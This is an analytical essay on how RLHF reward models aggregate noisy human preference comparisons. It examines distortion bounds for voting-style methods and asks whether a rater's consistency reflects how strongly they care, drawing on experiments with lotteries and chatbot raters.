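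Voting theorists expect any sensible rule to satisfy at least unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks higher. Unrestricted Bradley–Terry training satisfies it, but Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that training can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and pairs with very different features affect the loss most, so they can override a unanimous preference between two responses with similar features. Later work extended the result to some more flexible rewards.

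Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a weighted sum is from matching the votes. They allow a correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. These corrections apply only to responses that people have already judged, so a second method penalises the weighted sum itself for getting comparisons wrong. On a dataset of real preferences, the second method violated unanimous and majority preferences about 16% less often than ordinary Bradley–Terry training with the same kind of reward.

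Even this approach needs a unit. If the weights could grow without limit, the corrections would become negligible relative to the rewards, so Nasipuri and colleagues cap the weights and require a minimum gap between winners and losers. These conventions are harmless because they are not meant to show whose preference is stronger. But they suggest that a developer who wants a reward model, and not just a list of winners, can't avoid choosing a scale.

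### What noise says about strength of preference

The obvious objection to counting votes is that it ignores how much each person gains or loses. Suppose 55% of users gain 0.01 from getting y instead of x, and the other 45% lose 1. If nobody chooses wrongly, y wins with 55% of the votes, although users lose 0.44 on average.

Now suppose everyone chooses with noise, at β = 5. The users who would lose 1 still pick x more than 99% of the time. Those who would gain 0.01 are almost indifferent, so they pick y only 51% of the time. Response y now gets 28% of the votes and loses. The noise makes it possible to tell which group cares more, because people answer less consistently when their preferences are weak.

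Gölz and colleagues formalize this for users who have the same β and utilities between 0 and 1. They call the worst-case ratio described earlier the distortion. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 may achieve as little as half of it.

In traditional voting theory, where voters don't choose at random, distortion gets worse as the number of options grows, even for the best rules. With noisy choices it stays bounded however many responses there are. The limit comes from the bend in the logistic curve. Near zero, a difference d in utility moves a user's choice probability by almost βd/4. A difference of 1, the largest possible, moves it by only σ(β) − 1/2. The ratio of these two rates is

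(β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is the lower bound on distortion given earlier.

The worst case is a small minority with a lot at stake against a large majority with very little. At β = 5, suppose 2.5% of users value a response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every contest then splits 50–50. If each user answers only once, the votes don't distinguish *a* from the other responses, so a method with many responses to choose from will almost certainly pick a different one. But the average utility of *a* is 0.025, which is 2.53 times that of each other response (0.010). Several answers from each user might make it possible to identify *a*, but the bound still holds for any method that puts little probability on a response that loses all its contests.

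The table compares the push (the choice probability minus one half) of two users, one with 1 at stake and the other with 0.1.

| β | Push with 1 at stake, relative to 0.1 | Unavoidable distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 times | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9.3 times | 1.08 |
| 5 | 4.0 times | 2.53 |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 5.00 |
| 100 | 1.0 times | 50 |

When β is small, votes are almost proportional to stakes, so the total vote is nearly a sum of utilities and the loss almost vanishes. When β is large, both users' votes are close to the cap of one.

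Noise still increases the number of answers a method needs. If everyone prefers x by 0.1, it takes about 1,600 answers at β = 1 for x's lead to exceed two standard errors, and about 160,000 at β = 0.1. The table assumes an unlimited supply of answers, so it doesn't show that developers should want careless raters.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) runs a small test of this trade-off with choices simulated from people's ratings. In one of its two studies, a method that accounts for groups of raters had a distortion of 1.059 for the worst-off group at β = 4, compared with 1.069 without noise. The difference is tiny and the result did not hold everywhere, but it is consistent with the theory that less noise isn't always better.

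### Lotteries, Borda and limits on drift

Maximal lotteries and the Nash method reach the lower bound exactly, so no method can guarantee more from single answers. The proof is short. For any user, the push towards x over y is at most

(β/4) × u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × u(y).

Averaging over users gives the same inequality for average utilities. The Nash model is constructed to get at least half the votes against any rival, including the one with the highest average utility, so the average push towards the Nash model is not negative. Rearranging the inequality then shows that the best average utility is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) times the Nash model's. Gölz and colleagues write this factor as (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows.

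The Borda rule does worse. Its proof uses the inequality twice, so it guarantees only the square of the bound, which is 6.42 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations and unfavourable choices of which responses to compare for which Borda's distortion is at least 3.48 at β = 5 and at least (1 − o(1))β in general. For large β, this is twice the distortion of the lottery.

Standard training can do much worse still when a developer limits how far the trained model may drift from the original. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. About one user in 2,200 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Against c, b gets 0.050% of the votes and a gets 0.035%. So if nearly all comparisons involve c, the reward model will rank b above a, although a would get 73% of the votes in a direct comparison with b.

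This would be harmless if the trained model could produce c. But the original model may almost never produce c, and the limit on drift would then keep the trained model from producing it often. The choice is then effectively between a and b, and standard training favours b, whose average utility is about 220 times lower. The loss in such cases grows exponentially with β, which Gölz and colleagues write as e^Ω(β). The result also applies to DPO, which they show is equivalent to standard training in their model.

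The example depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the two match. The Nash method keeps its guarantee either way, because it is compared with the models the limit on drift allows.

If a user picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6, and the Nash method's distortion is at most 2.34. They consider this quite reasonable for a worst case. The guarantee covers only the average over all users, not each group. In the coffee ratings of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the Nash method's distortion for the worst-off group was 1.267 at β = 4, compared with 1.093 for the method that accounts for groups.

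### One β and one range for everybody

The bounds compare average utilities, so they rely on a common unit even though the rules only count votes. Putting everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 limits everyone's stakes to the same maximum. Using one β for everyone implies that a given difference in utility makes everyone's choices equally consistent. With β = 5, these two assumptions limit every user to a range of 4.6 JNDs. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), which studies full rankings instead of comparisons, also uses a range of 0 to 1 and a single β for all voters.

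The ratio also needs a common zero. Adding half a unit to every user's utility for every response changes no votes, but it raises the averages in the earlier worst case from 0.025 and 0.010 to 0.525 and 0.510, which lowers the ratio from 2.53 to 1.03. The distortion can therefore be large even when the loss is small, if both responses are nearly worthless to most people.

If β differs between people, the same bounds hold for noise-weighted average utility. Let β_max be the highest β in the population, and multiply each user's utilities by that user's β divided by β_max. The rescaled utilities still lie between 0 and 1, and every user now follows the choice model with β = β_max. All the proofs apply, so the Nash method guarantees a share of the best possible noise-weighted average utility, which is the quantity in Ng's sum.

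Someone who wants to count Ines's and Omar's units equally gets a weaker guarantee. The inequality for the push holds for each user separately, with that user's own β. Using the steepest slope for all of the Nash model's utility and the shallowest for all of its rival's gives a distortion of at most

(β_max/4) / (σ(β_min) − 1/2),

where β_min is the lowest β. For a population of raters like Ines and Omar this is 4.33, compared with 2.07 if all were like Ines and 1.08 if all were like Omar.

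This can actually occur. Suppose 4.1% of users are like Omar, who values a at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest are like Ines, who values a at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison again splits evenly, yet the average utility of a is 4.33 times that of any other response. The people who lose here are those who care a lot and choose erratically.

Adding noise no longer solves this problem. If everyone's β falls by the same factor, the bound tends to β_max/β_min (4 for Ines and Omar) instead of 1. We can infer how much is at stake from noisy choices only if people with the same amount at stake are equally noisy.

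A supporter of voting may reply that the goal is to give each person an equal say, not to maximize average utility. By that standard Omar should get a full vote, which he doesn't when 27% of his answers go against his own preference. The developer could give him the same say as Ines by asking him about the same pair several times and counting only his more frequent answer. But each of the 55% who gain 0.01 from y would then count as much as each of the 45% who lose 1, so y would win again.

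## Whether a consistent rater is one who cares more

Noisy votes can show who cares more only if two separate claims hold. The within-person claim is that someone chooses more consistently when the options differ more in value to them. The between-person claim is that the more consistent of two people cares more.

People can choose more consistently when they care more, even if the more consistent of two people isn't the one who cares more. Similarly, people raise their voices as they get angrier, but the louder of two people may just have a louder voice. In the logit model, rater i's log odds of picking x over y are β_iΔ_i, where Δ_i is the rater's utility difference between x and y and β_i is the inverse of their choice noise. If a rater's β stays the same from pair to pair, larger log odds mean a larger Δ. Between two raters, larger log odds may come from a larger β or a larger Δ.

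A developer who reads reward gaps as strengths of preference must assume that the gaps are proportional to how much raters care, not just that consistent raters tend to care more. If the gap is 4 for Ines and 1 for Omar, the developer must assume that Ines cares four times as much.

Edgeworth measured pleasure in noticeable steps, which makes it true by definition that a more consistent rater cares more. Anyone who thinks strength of preference is something else needs a separate measure of it to compare with consistency. Researchers have used the money at stake, people's own statements of how strongly they prefer an option, and their willingness to leave a choice to chance. Someone who denies that there is any fact about whose preference is stronger won't accept any of these as a test.

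### Repeated choices between lotteries

If a researcher fits a logit model to someone's choices, the pairs on which that person wavered automatically get small utility differences, so testing the within-person claim on the same choices assumes what it is meant to test. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, avoided this by estimating utilities from one set of choices and checking consistency in another. They asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between pairs of money lotteries. Each student saw 37 pairs four times, with other pairs in between, and another 20 pairs once. They estimated each student's taste for risk from the 20 single choices, then used this to calculate the utility difference between the lotteries in each of the 37 repeated pairs for that student.

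The students made the same choice all four times in 81% of cases, though all but three wavered on at least one pair. They were more consistent on pairs with larger utility differences, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs. They wavered about half the time in a group of pairs with very close lotteries, but only 1.5% of the time in a group where one lottery was much better. This is good evidence for the within-person claim, but the utility difference explained only about 5% of the variation in consistency across students and pairs. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, because four answers give only a rough measure of a choice probability.

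Some economists think that people change their answers on purpose. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) cites an experiment in which Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva told people that they would get the same question three times in a row, and many still gave different answers. These people may have wanted to hedge, or to avoid regretting a single choice. If so, their inconsistency would reflect a preference for mixing answers, not a weak preference between the options.

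Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and found that participants had mixed their answers mainly on pairs whose average payoffs were at most $7.25 apart, and rarely on pairs at least $15 apart, as the within-person claim predicts. They also tested whether their own students were mixing deliberately. After the repeated choices, each student could pick an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, and a draw from the urn would decide. A student who had wanted a three-to-one mix could therefore choose it directly. Students chose a mixed urn 945 times, but the mix matched their earlier four choices in only 15% of those cases. So some people do like to leave a choice to chance, but this doesn't explain most of their inconsistency.

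To test whether stakes matter, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 225 online participants the 37 pairs twice, once as before and once with a "tax" that halved every prize. Participants could pick either lottery or let a free coin toss decide. They used the coin on 4.7% of the ordinary pairs and 5.5% of the taxed ones, a small increase but unlikely to be due to chance. The within-person claim predicts this increase because halving the prizes brings the lotteries closer together in utility. However, the experiment measured willingness to leave a choice to a coin, not errors, and the sums were small. Participants earned £6.66 in total on average.

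Other researchers ask people directly how precise their preference between two lotteries is. Imprecision in this sense is close to what economists call cognitive uncertainty, a person's own doubt about which option is best for them. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, this research also suggests that preferences are less precise when people are nearly indifferent between the options.

People can waver over decisions that matter a great deal to them. *Deliberately Stochastic* also describes data from Germany's university admissions, where applicants have to submit several rankings of universities, and reports patterns similar to those in the laboratory. But an applicant may care a lot about getting a place and very little about which of two similar universities offers it, so even this case is compatible with the within-person claim.

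None of these experiments tests whether a student who wavers on 15 pairs cares less about the money than one who wavers on two.

### Reasons for hesitating

The between-person claim would be safe if people hesitated only when they cared little, but they also hesitate for other reasons.

Sometimes inconsistent raters really are indifferent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator scored exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. In 57% of these cases, they judged that the content, such as a routine greeting, gave no basis for a preference. Inconsistency over such content does show a lack of concern, and it is reasonable to give the answers little weight.

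In another 32% of the cases, Ghafouri and colleagues thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot by weighing conflicting considerations. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87, and later scored the same answer at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind.

Such trade-offs can make a large concern look small. Suppose a hospice nurse compares two answers to a patient who asks how long she has left. The nurse values the frankness of one answer at 11 units and the gentleness of the other at 10, with a random error of about 10% in her impression of each. Under the probit model, she picks the frank answer 75% of the time, so the 1-unit difference is one JND. If she compares a neat table worth 2 units with an untidy one worth 1, again with 10% errors, the difference is still 1 unit,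 but she picks the neat table practically every time, and the difference is 6.6 JNDs. Measured in JNDs, her preference about the dying patient has less than a sixth of the weight of an equal preference about the table. If errors grow with the size of what people are weighing, even the within-person claim fails for comparisons of this kind.

Poor perception has a similar effect. Suppose Huda, who reads English as her third language, misses an idiom in response x that reverses the meaning of a warning. She would care as much as anyone if she noticed it. In the theory of rational inattention that Xing uses, people pay attention only as far as it is worth the effort, and β is one divided by the cost of attention. If the better response is worth 2 units more to both readers, a fluent reader with a cost of 1 picks it 88% of the time, while Huda, with a cost of 4, picks it 62% of the time.

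Raters also get tired. Suppose Ines and Omar each answer one comparison in ten at random, without reading it. Ines's share for x falls from 98.2% to 93.4%, and her reward gap from 4 to 2.65. Omar's gap falls only from 1 to 0.89. Occasional carelessness therefore shrinks the steadier rater's gap by a third and the other's by about a ninth, although neither has changed how much they care. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*) suggest that stressful or distressing work may also shift which response raters prefer. Raters who work under the same conditions could then shift in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel. They propose a way to check for this but have not measured it.

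Vague instructions can make a rater with two firm opinions look indifferent. Suppose a developer asks for the "more appropriate" of two replies to someone arranging a funeral, one tactful and the other listing every cost. On some days the rater takes "appropriate" to mean tactful and would pick the tactful reply 95% of the time, and on others he takes it to mean complete and would pick that reply 5% of the time. If both readings are equally common, his answers split evenly and the reward model assigns the two replies equal reward.

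### Steady answers without strong feelings

Practice can also make people consistent about things that hardly matter to them. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found that people who faced the same gambles again chose more consistently over time, but did not choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often. The participants may have been discovering their own tastes, which needn't match the average payoff, or they may have been repeating their earlier choices. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that the gambles came to matter more to them.

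A simple rule has the same effect. A rater paid by the hour could always pick the response with more headings, which takes a second and will give the same answer next week. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of answers that use a chatbot's stored memories of its user, compared 12 features of the answers and found that the number of headings and the length best predicted which answer people strongly preferred. Some participants may well have liked headings and length for good reasons, and their choices alone can't show whether they did or were just following a rule.

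Paying annotators for consistency could encourage such rules by making them more profitable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme in which a developer repeats some comparisons and bases an annotator's contract on how often the two answers agree. It assumes that "a fully committed annotator" will be consistent over time. Commitment here means effort, not caring which response wins. Even a hard-working rater may change her mind because she notices something new the second time, whereas a lazy rater who follows a rule will give the same answer both times.

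A rater who cares about only one thing is also likely to be consistent. Another hospice nurse, who thinks only frankness matters, would see no trade-off and pick the frank answer every time. A pooled model would give her more weight than the nurse who also worries about frightening the patient.

### Income, education and age

An experiment with Dutch households suggests that the people with the most at stake are not the most consistent, as they should be if caring explained most of the difference in consistency between people. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured how well each person's decisions fitted a single set of preferences. The sample was 1,182 households, according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about the study. Each person made 25 decisions, dividing tokens between a blue and a red account each time. The computer varied the limits at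 random, so moving a token out of one account might add more or less than one token to the other.

Such decisions can contradict each other even if no question comes up twice. Suppose that in one round a person can have up to 60 blue tokens or 100 red ones, or any mixture along the line between them, and chooses 45 blue and 25 red. In another round the limits are 100 blue or 60 red, and the person chooses 25 blue and 45 red. In each round the person could have taken the other round's mixture and had tokens to spare. If the person always prefers more tokens, no fixed set of preferences produces both decisions.

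Consistency varied a great deal within and between social groups. In a 2011 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that high-income and more educated people were more consistent than low-income and less educated people, men more than women, and younger people more than older ones. A person whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. This held after they controlled for income, education and family structure, and they say that controlling for risk tolerance and the results of a personality test made little difference.

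They interpret consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions. On that interpretation, wealthier people chose more consistently because they had a higher β, not stronger preferences. The pattern is also hard to explain by how much people cared. A given sum of money usually matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, so if everybody had the same β, poorer people should have chosen more consistently. They chose less consistently, which suggests that their β was low enough to outweigh their greater stake.

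This is probably the best evidence against the between-person claim, but it is indirect. Dividing tokens is not much like comparing chatbot answers, and nobody asked the participants how much the tokens mattered to them. Making choices that fit one set of preferences is also a different kind of consistency from giving the same answer twice. The Zurich lottery experiment, which did repeat questions, found partly similar results. Women were slightly less consistent than men, by roughly one stray answer for every ten pairs, with four answers per pair. Age made no difference, but the participants were students with a median age of 24, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect.

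### What raters do when asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is unusual because it records both how strongly raters preferred a response and whether they would choose it again. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, rating one as much better than, slightly better than, or about the same as the other. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

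| First answer | Comparisons | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

These figures translate roughly into reward gaps. A rater who picks a response with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs in a row had the same p, and nobody switched to "about the same", 73.9% agreement would imply that p is about 85% and the gap is 1.70. For "slightly better", p would be about 71% and the gap 0.88. The gap for a strong stated preference would then be about twice the gap for a weak one.

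This supports the within-person claim for people who judge AI answers, although a 15-point difference could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. Even people who presumably cared about the answers to their own questions agreed with themselves only 68% of the time.

PRISM annotators gave clearly different scores to near-identical exchanges 20% of the time overall, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median annotator did so 56% of the time. Presumably the annotators with the most repeats were much steadier than the typical one. Annotators who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

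Wording also affects ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an older experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The rightmost pair was almost four times as popular as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. A rater who favored one position in this way would look consistent if a developer always showed the responses in the same order, but inconsistent if the developer shuffled them.

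Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and then justified half of their choices. For four of those ten, the page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

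The raters may have missed the swaps because they forgot two short texts they had just read for the first time, not because they didn't care which answer won. The page did not show the answers side by side, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Wu notes that people notice more often when someone reverses their answers on moral questions, though they still miss about 67% of the changes. That fits the idea that people hold on to choices that matter to them, although the results come from separate experiments with different materials.

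No study of raters appears to have tested whether the more consistent ones care more. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measures both stated strength of preference and consistency but does not compare one rater with another, and its ten raters would be too few for that. Ghafouri and colleagues compare annotators' consistency, and Wu reports how many swaps each participant noticed, but neither asked people how much they cared.

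### The case for the between-person claim

The between-person claim is most plausible for people who have no opinion. In a classic study of public opinion that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question months apart almost as if at random, and he concluded that they had no stable attitude. People who care about a question have usually thought about it, whereas someone with no view on it can be consistent only by luck or habit. If a dataset contains many raters with no view, pooled training is right to give them little weight.

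The lottery experiment also provides some support. Students who wavered more in the repeated choices also chose mixed urns more often, with a correlation of 0.78. Choosing a mixed urn is a separate sign that someone doesn't mind much which lottery they get, and it is hard to explain by slips of attention. But the students all faced the same pairs, and a pair that is close for someone with one attitude to risk may be lopsided for someone with another. The students who wavered more may have cared about money as much as anyone, but had tastes that made more of the 37 pairs close.

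In the harm ratings, less consistent annotators also gave lower ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. The strict annotators may have cared more about harm and so had firmer views. But a person who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may produce part of the correlation.

People who care more may also try harder. A rater with twice the stake might read twice as carefully, and so have both twice the Δ and twice the β, which would make the reward gap four times as large. The consistent rater would then care more, but the reward gap would overstate the difference.

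How much we can infer about caring from consistency therefore depends on whether β or Δ varies more between raters. Suppose log β and log Δ are independent and normally distributed across raters, with variances w and v respectively. If one rater's gap is k times another's, the best guess (on the logarithmic scale) is that the first cares k^(v/(v + w)) times as much. For Ines and Omar, k is 4.

| Spread of β and Δ between raters (standard deviation of the logarithm) | Best guess for how much more Ines cares |
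|---|---|
| β does not vary | 4 times |
| Δ varies twice as much as β | 3 times |
| Both vary equally | 2 times |
| β varies twice as much as Δ | 1.3 times |
| Δ does not vary | Equally |

Setting β to 1 for everybody corresponds to the top row. The tilted-bar experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since β varied sixfold among 25 people who had no obvious reason to care differently about the angle of a bar. The bottom row is also hard to believe, because people plainly differ in how much they care about, say, a joke about religion. A developer who knew only the raters' choices would have to guess at a row in between, and could reasonably think that Ines probably cares more than Omar without accepting that she cares four times as much.

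### Who gains weight if the link fails

If consistency is mostly a matter of skill and circumstances, pooled training favours people who find choosing easy. If the pattern in the Dutch experiment held for rating AI answers, it would favour richer, better educated, younger and male raters. Fluent readers would count for more than people working in a second language, and experienced raters for more than newcomers. Someone who cares about only one aspect of an answer, or follows a fixed rule, would outweigh someone who sees merit in both responses.

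A modest difference in β can change which response wins. Suppose one group of raters prefers response x, another prefers y, and everyone has 1 unit at stake. The first group has a β of 1.25 and picks x 78% of the time, while the second has a β of 1 and picks y 73% of the time. Response x then wins even if only 46% of the raters are in the first group.

It is unclear whether demographic groups of raters differ this much. In the harm ratings, annotators' traits hardly predicted how inconsistent they were, so on that task the advantage may go more to individuals than to recognisable groups.

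Developers might not notice these shifts in their usual tests. Wu trained reward models after reversing a random share of the labels in a public dataset. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a small model, and reversing about 33% halved it for a larger one. But reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The comparison is loose because Wu reversed labels across the whole dataset, not for one group. Still, accuracy on test pairs depends only on which response gets the higher score, so a group's noisy answers could shrink the reward gaps on the questions it cares about with little change in accuracy.

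## Unanimous and deterministic preferences

Noise makes reward gaps smaller, but without any noise the gaps have no definite size. Suppose raters compare x with y ten times and pick x every time. The best-fitting gap is ln(p̄/(1 − p̄)), where p̄ is the share of answers that favor x, and this divides by zero when p̄ is 1. The training loss is 0.0067 per answer at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits the answers best.

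Statisticians knew about this long before anyone trained a reward model. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) describe a drawback of the model, which is that estimated probabilities can reach 0 or 1, leaving some scores without a finite estimate. They credit L. R. Ford with working out in 1957 exactly when this happens.

### When a finite estimate exists

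Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) state Ford's condition for finite scores in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. However you divide the responses into two groups, some response in the second group must have beaten some response in the first at least once. Equivalently, if you draw an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten, finite scores exist exactly when you can follow the arrows from any response to any other. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, comparisons that link all the responses aren't enough, because the wins also have to run in both directions.

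| Answers about x, y and z | Can you get from z back to x? | Gap, x over y | Gap, y over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x beats y 3–1, y beats z 3–1 | Yes | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| x beats y 3–1, y beats z 4–0 | No | 1.10 | No finite value |
| x beats y 100–0, y beats z 100–0 | No | No finite value | No finite value |
| The same, and z beats x once | Yes | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In the second row nobody ever picked z, so its score falls without limit while x and y keep an ordinary gap. The last two rows differ by one answer out of 201. That answer doesn't compare x with y, yet it makes the gap between them finite, even though every rater who compared them picked x. Wu, Junker and Niezink suggest analysing the groups separately when the condition fails. That is reasonable for ranking sports teams, but a developer needs one reward model for everything.

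A small sample can also be unanimous by chance. Ines picks y 1.8% of the time, but if she answers only ten times, there is an 83% chance that she picks x every time. With 100 answers, the chance is still 16%. So a developer who fits a separate model to each rater will often find that a fairly consistent rater looks perfectly consistent.

The data for reward models fail Ford's condition almost everywhere. Developers typically compare each response with one other response, once, so an arrow runs from x to y and no path leads back. If a reward model could give each response any score, every score gap in the training data would be infinite. Sun and colleagues face the same problem when they prove that a neural network can learn the right choice probabilities. The usual measure of error becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to an answer that can occur, so they cap how much any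 one prediction can add to it.

### What stops the gap from growing

One simple repair is to add half a win to each side before fitting. After n unanimous wins the gap is then

ln((n + ½)/½) = ln(2n + 1),

which is 3.0 after 10 wins, 5.3 after 100 and 7.6 after 1,000. After a single win it is ln 3, exactly one JND, although one answer can't show how reliably anybody prefers x.

Developers of reward models usually limit the gap in other ways. Most commonly, according to Lambert, they go through the training data only once, to avoid overfitting. While the raters agree, each answer raises the gap by the step size times 1 − σ(g), so the increases shrink as the gap grows, and training ends before the gap gets very large. Another method is a weight penalty, a term added to the training loss that grows with the square of the model's weights. The table shows the effect of each method on the simplest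 reward model, whose only weight is the gap g.

| Unanimous wins | Half a win added to each side | Penalty of g²/2 | One pass with a step size of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The values in every column rise with the number of answers, and the columns differ because of the developer's settings. None of the values depends on how much anyone cares about the choice.

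Suppose 1,000 raters compare two copies of an answer, one with a word typed twice, and all pick the clean copy. Another 1,000 raters compare two replies to the parent of a feverish baby, and 700 prefer the reply that sends the family straight to hospital over the one that suggests waiting. With half a win added to each side, the reward gap is 7.6 for the typing error and 0.85 for the hospital advice.

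The two gaps have opposite signs when the hospital reply contains the typing error and the other reply doesn't. If the reward model adds them, it scores the error-free reply 6.75 higher and predicts that 99.9% of raters will prefer it. But if everyone cares more about the baby than about the typing, 70% will pick the reply with the error.

In a real reward model, n is effectively the number of times a similar difference comes up anywhere in the data, rather than the number of times people compared one particular pair, because the model scores responses from features that many of them share. If raters reject typing errors on every prompt, each prompt pushes the same weights in the same direction, and the gap for typing errors grows with how common they are. If raters prefer the more detailed answer on 88% of prompts and the shorter one on the rest, the model learns a gap of about 2 for detail,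 even if raters always make the same choice on any given pair. This gap stays finite because preferences differ between prompts. The unit then includes variation in what suits different questions, as well as one rater's choice noise.

Near-duplicate comparisons inflate the count too. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated, and that a reward model overfits if it trains on them as though they were independent. OpenAI therefore averaged the loss within each prompt, so a prompt with 36 pairs counted no more than one with 6. Even with this averaging, a flaw that appears on many prompts still gets a larger reward gap than an equally bad flaw that appears on few.

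### Raters who never waver but disagree

Gaps can also be finite when no rater has any choice noise, as long as the raters disagree. If 90% of raters always pick x and the other 10% always pick y, the pooled gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. The estimate approaches this value as answers accumulate. With half a win added to each side, it is 2.15 after 100 answers and 2.19 after 1,000. The gap depends only on the share of raters who prefer x, not on how strongly raters prefer either option. It is 2.2 whether the 90% gain 1 unit of utility from x and the 10% lose 100, or the 90% gain 100 and the 10% lose 1.

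A split of 75 to 25 gives a gap of exactly one JND, even when every rater knows which response they prefer. The logit formula still has an interpretation in this case if the randomness lies in which rater happens to answer, as Sun and colleagues read it. The gap is then the typical rater's utility difference divided by the spread of opinion between raters. If everybody came to care ten times as much, both would grow tenfold and the gap would stay the same. On this reading, the unit is the amount of disagreement between raters, so an improvement of a given size counts for less on a topic that divides them.

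Majority labels remove even this unit, because a pair on which raters split 90 to 10 is almost always recorded as a win for x. Without the minority votes that kept the reward gap at 2.2, the gap grows as if the raters were unanimous.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how often annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets that Huang and colleagues reweighted, and how reward models handle that disagreement. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures don't count pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference as disagreements. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and noted possible causes, which included length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

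They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but it is based on their own reading of the examples rather than on asking the same annotator twice, and their readings agreed only moderately.

They also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the two datasets, using a small Llama model. For MultiPref pairs on which no annotator opposed the majority, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on every individual answer. These correspond to reward gaps of roughly 1.3 and 0.7, so training on majority labels nearly doubled the gap. Even on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave one response a 66% chance of winning.

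Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps on pairs that divided the annotators and pairs they agreed on, whichever labels they used. They also trained a model to predict ratings from 1 to 5 directly. Its average gap with aggregated labels was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on divided ones. All these gaps are modest, which suggests that early stopping and generalisation strongly restrain real reward models. The main problem in this experiment was that the models' scores hardly distinguished a response that everyone prefers from one that some people prefer and others reject.

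### A rater with no threshold

The same infinity arises in the JND theories. In the sums of Ng and of Argenziano and Gilboa, a person's utility is weighted by 1/δ, where δ is the size of that person's JND. The weight grows without limit as δ shrinks towards zero, so someone who noticed every difference would outweigh everybody else together. If two such people disagreed, the sum would be undefined, because it would subtract one infinite amount from another.

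Ng can reply that no real person has a threshold of zero. He is surely right about tastes such as sweetness, but the reply is weaker for raters. Suppose Piet always picks the shorter response. If two responses differ in length, asking him repeatedly won't reveal how far apart they are for him. His choices only rank the responses, so they fit any utility function that gives the same order. Strictly speaking, the number of JNDs between x and y is undefined for him, not infinite, because he has no unit in which to count them.

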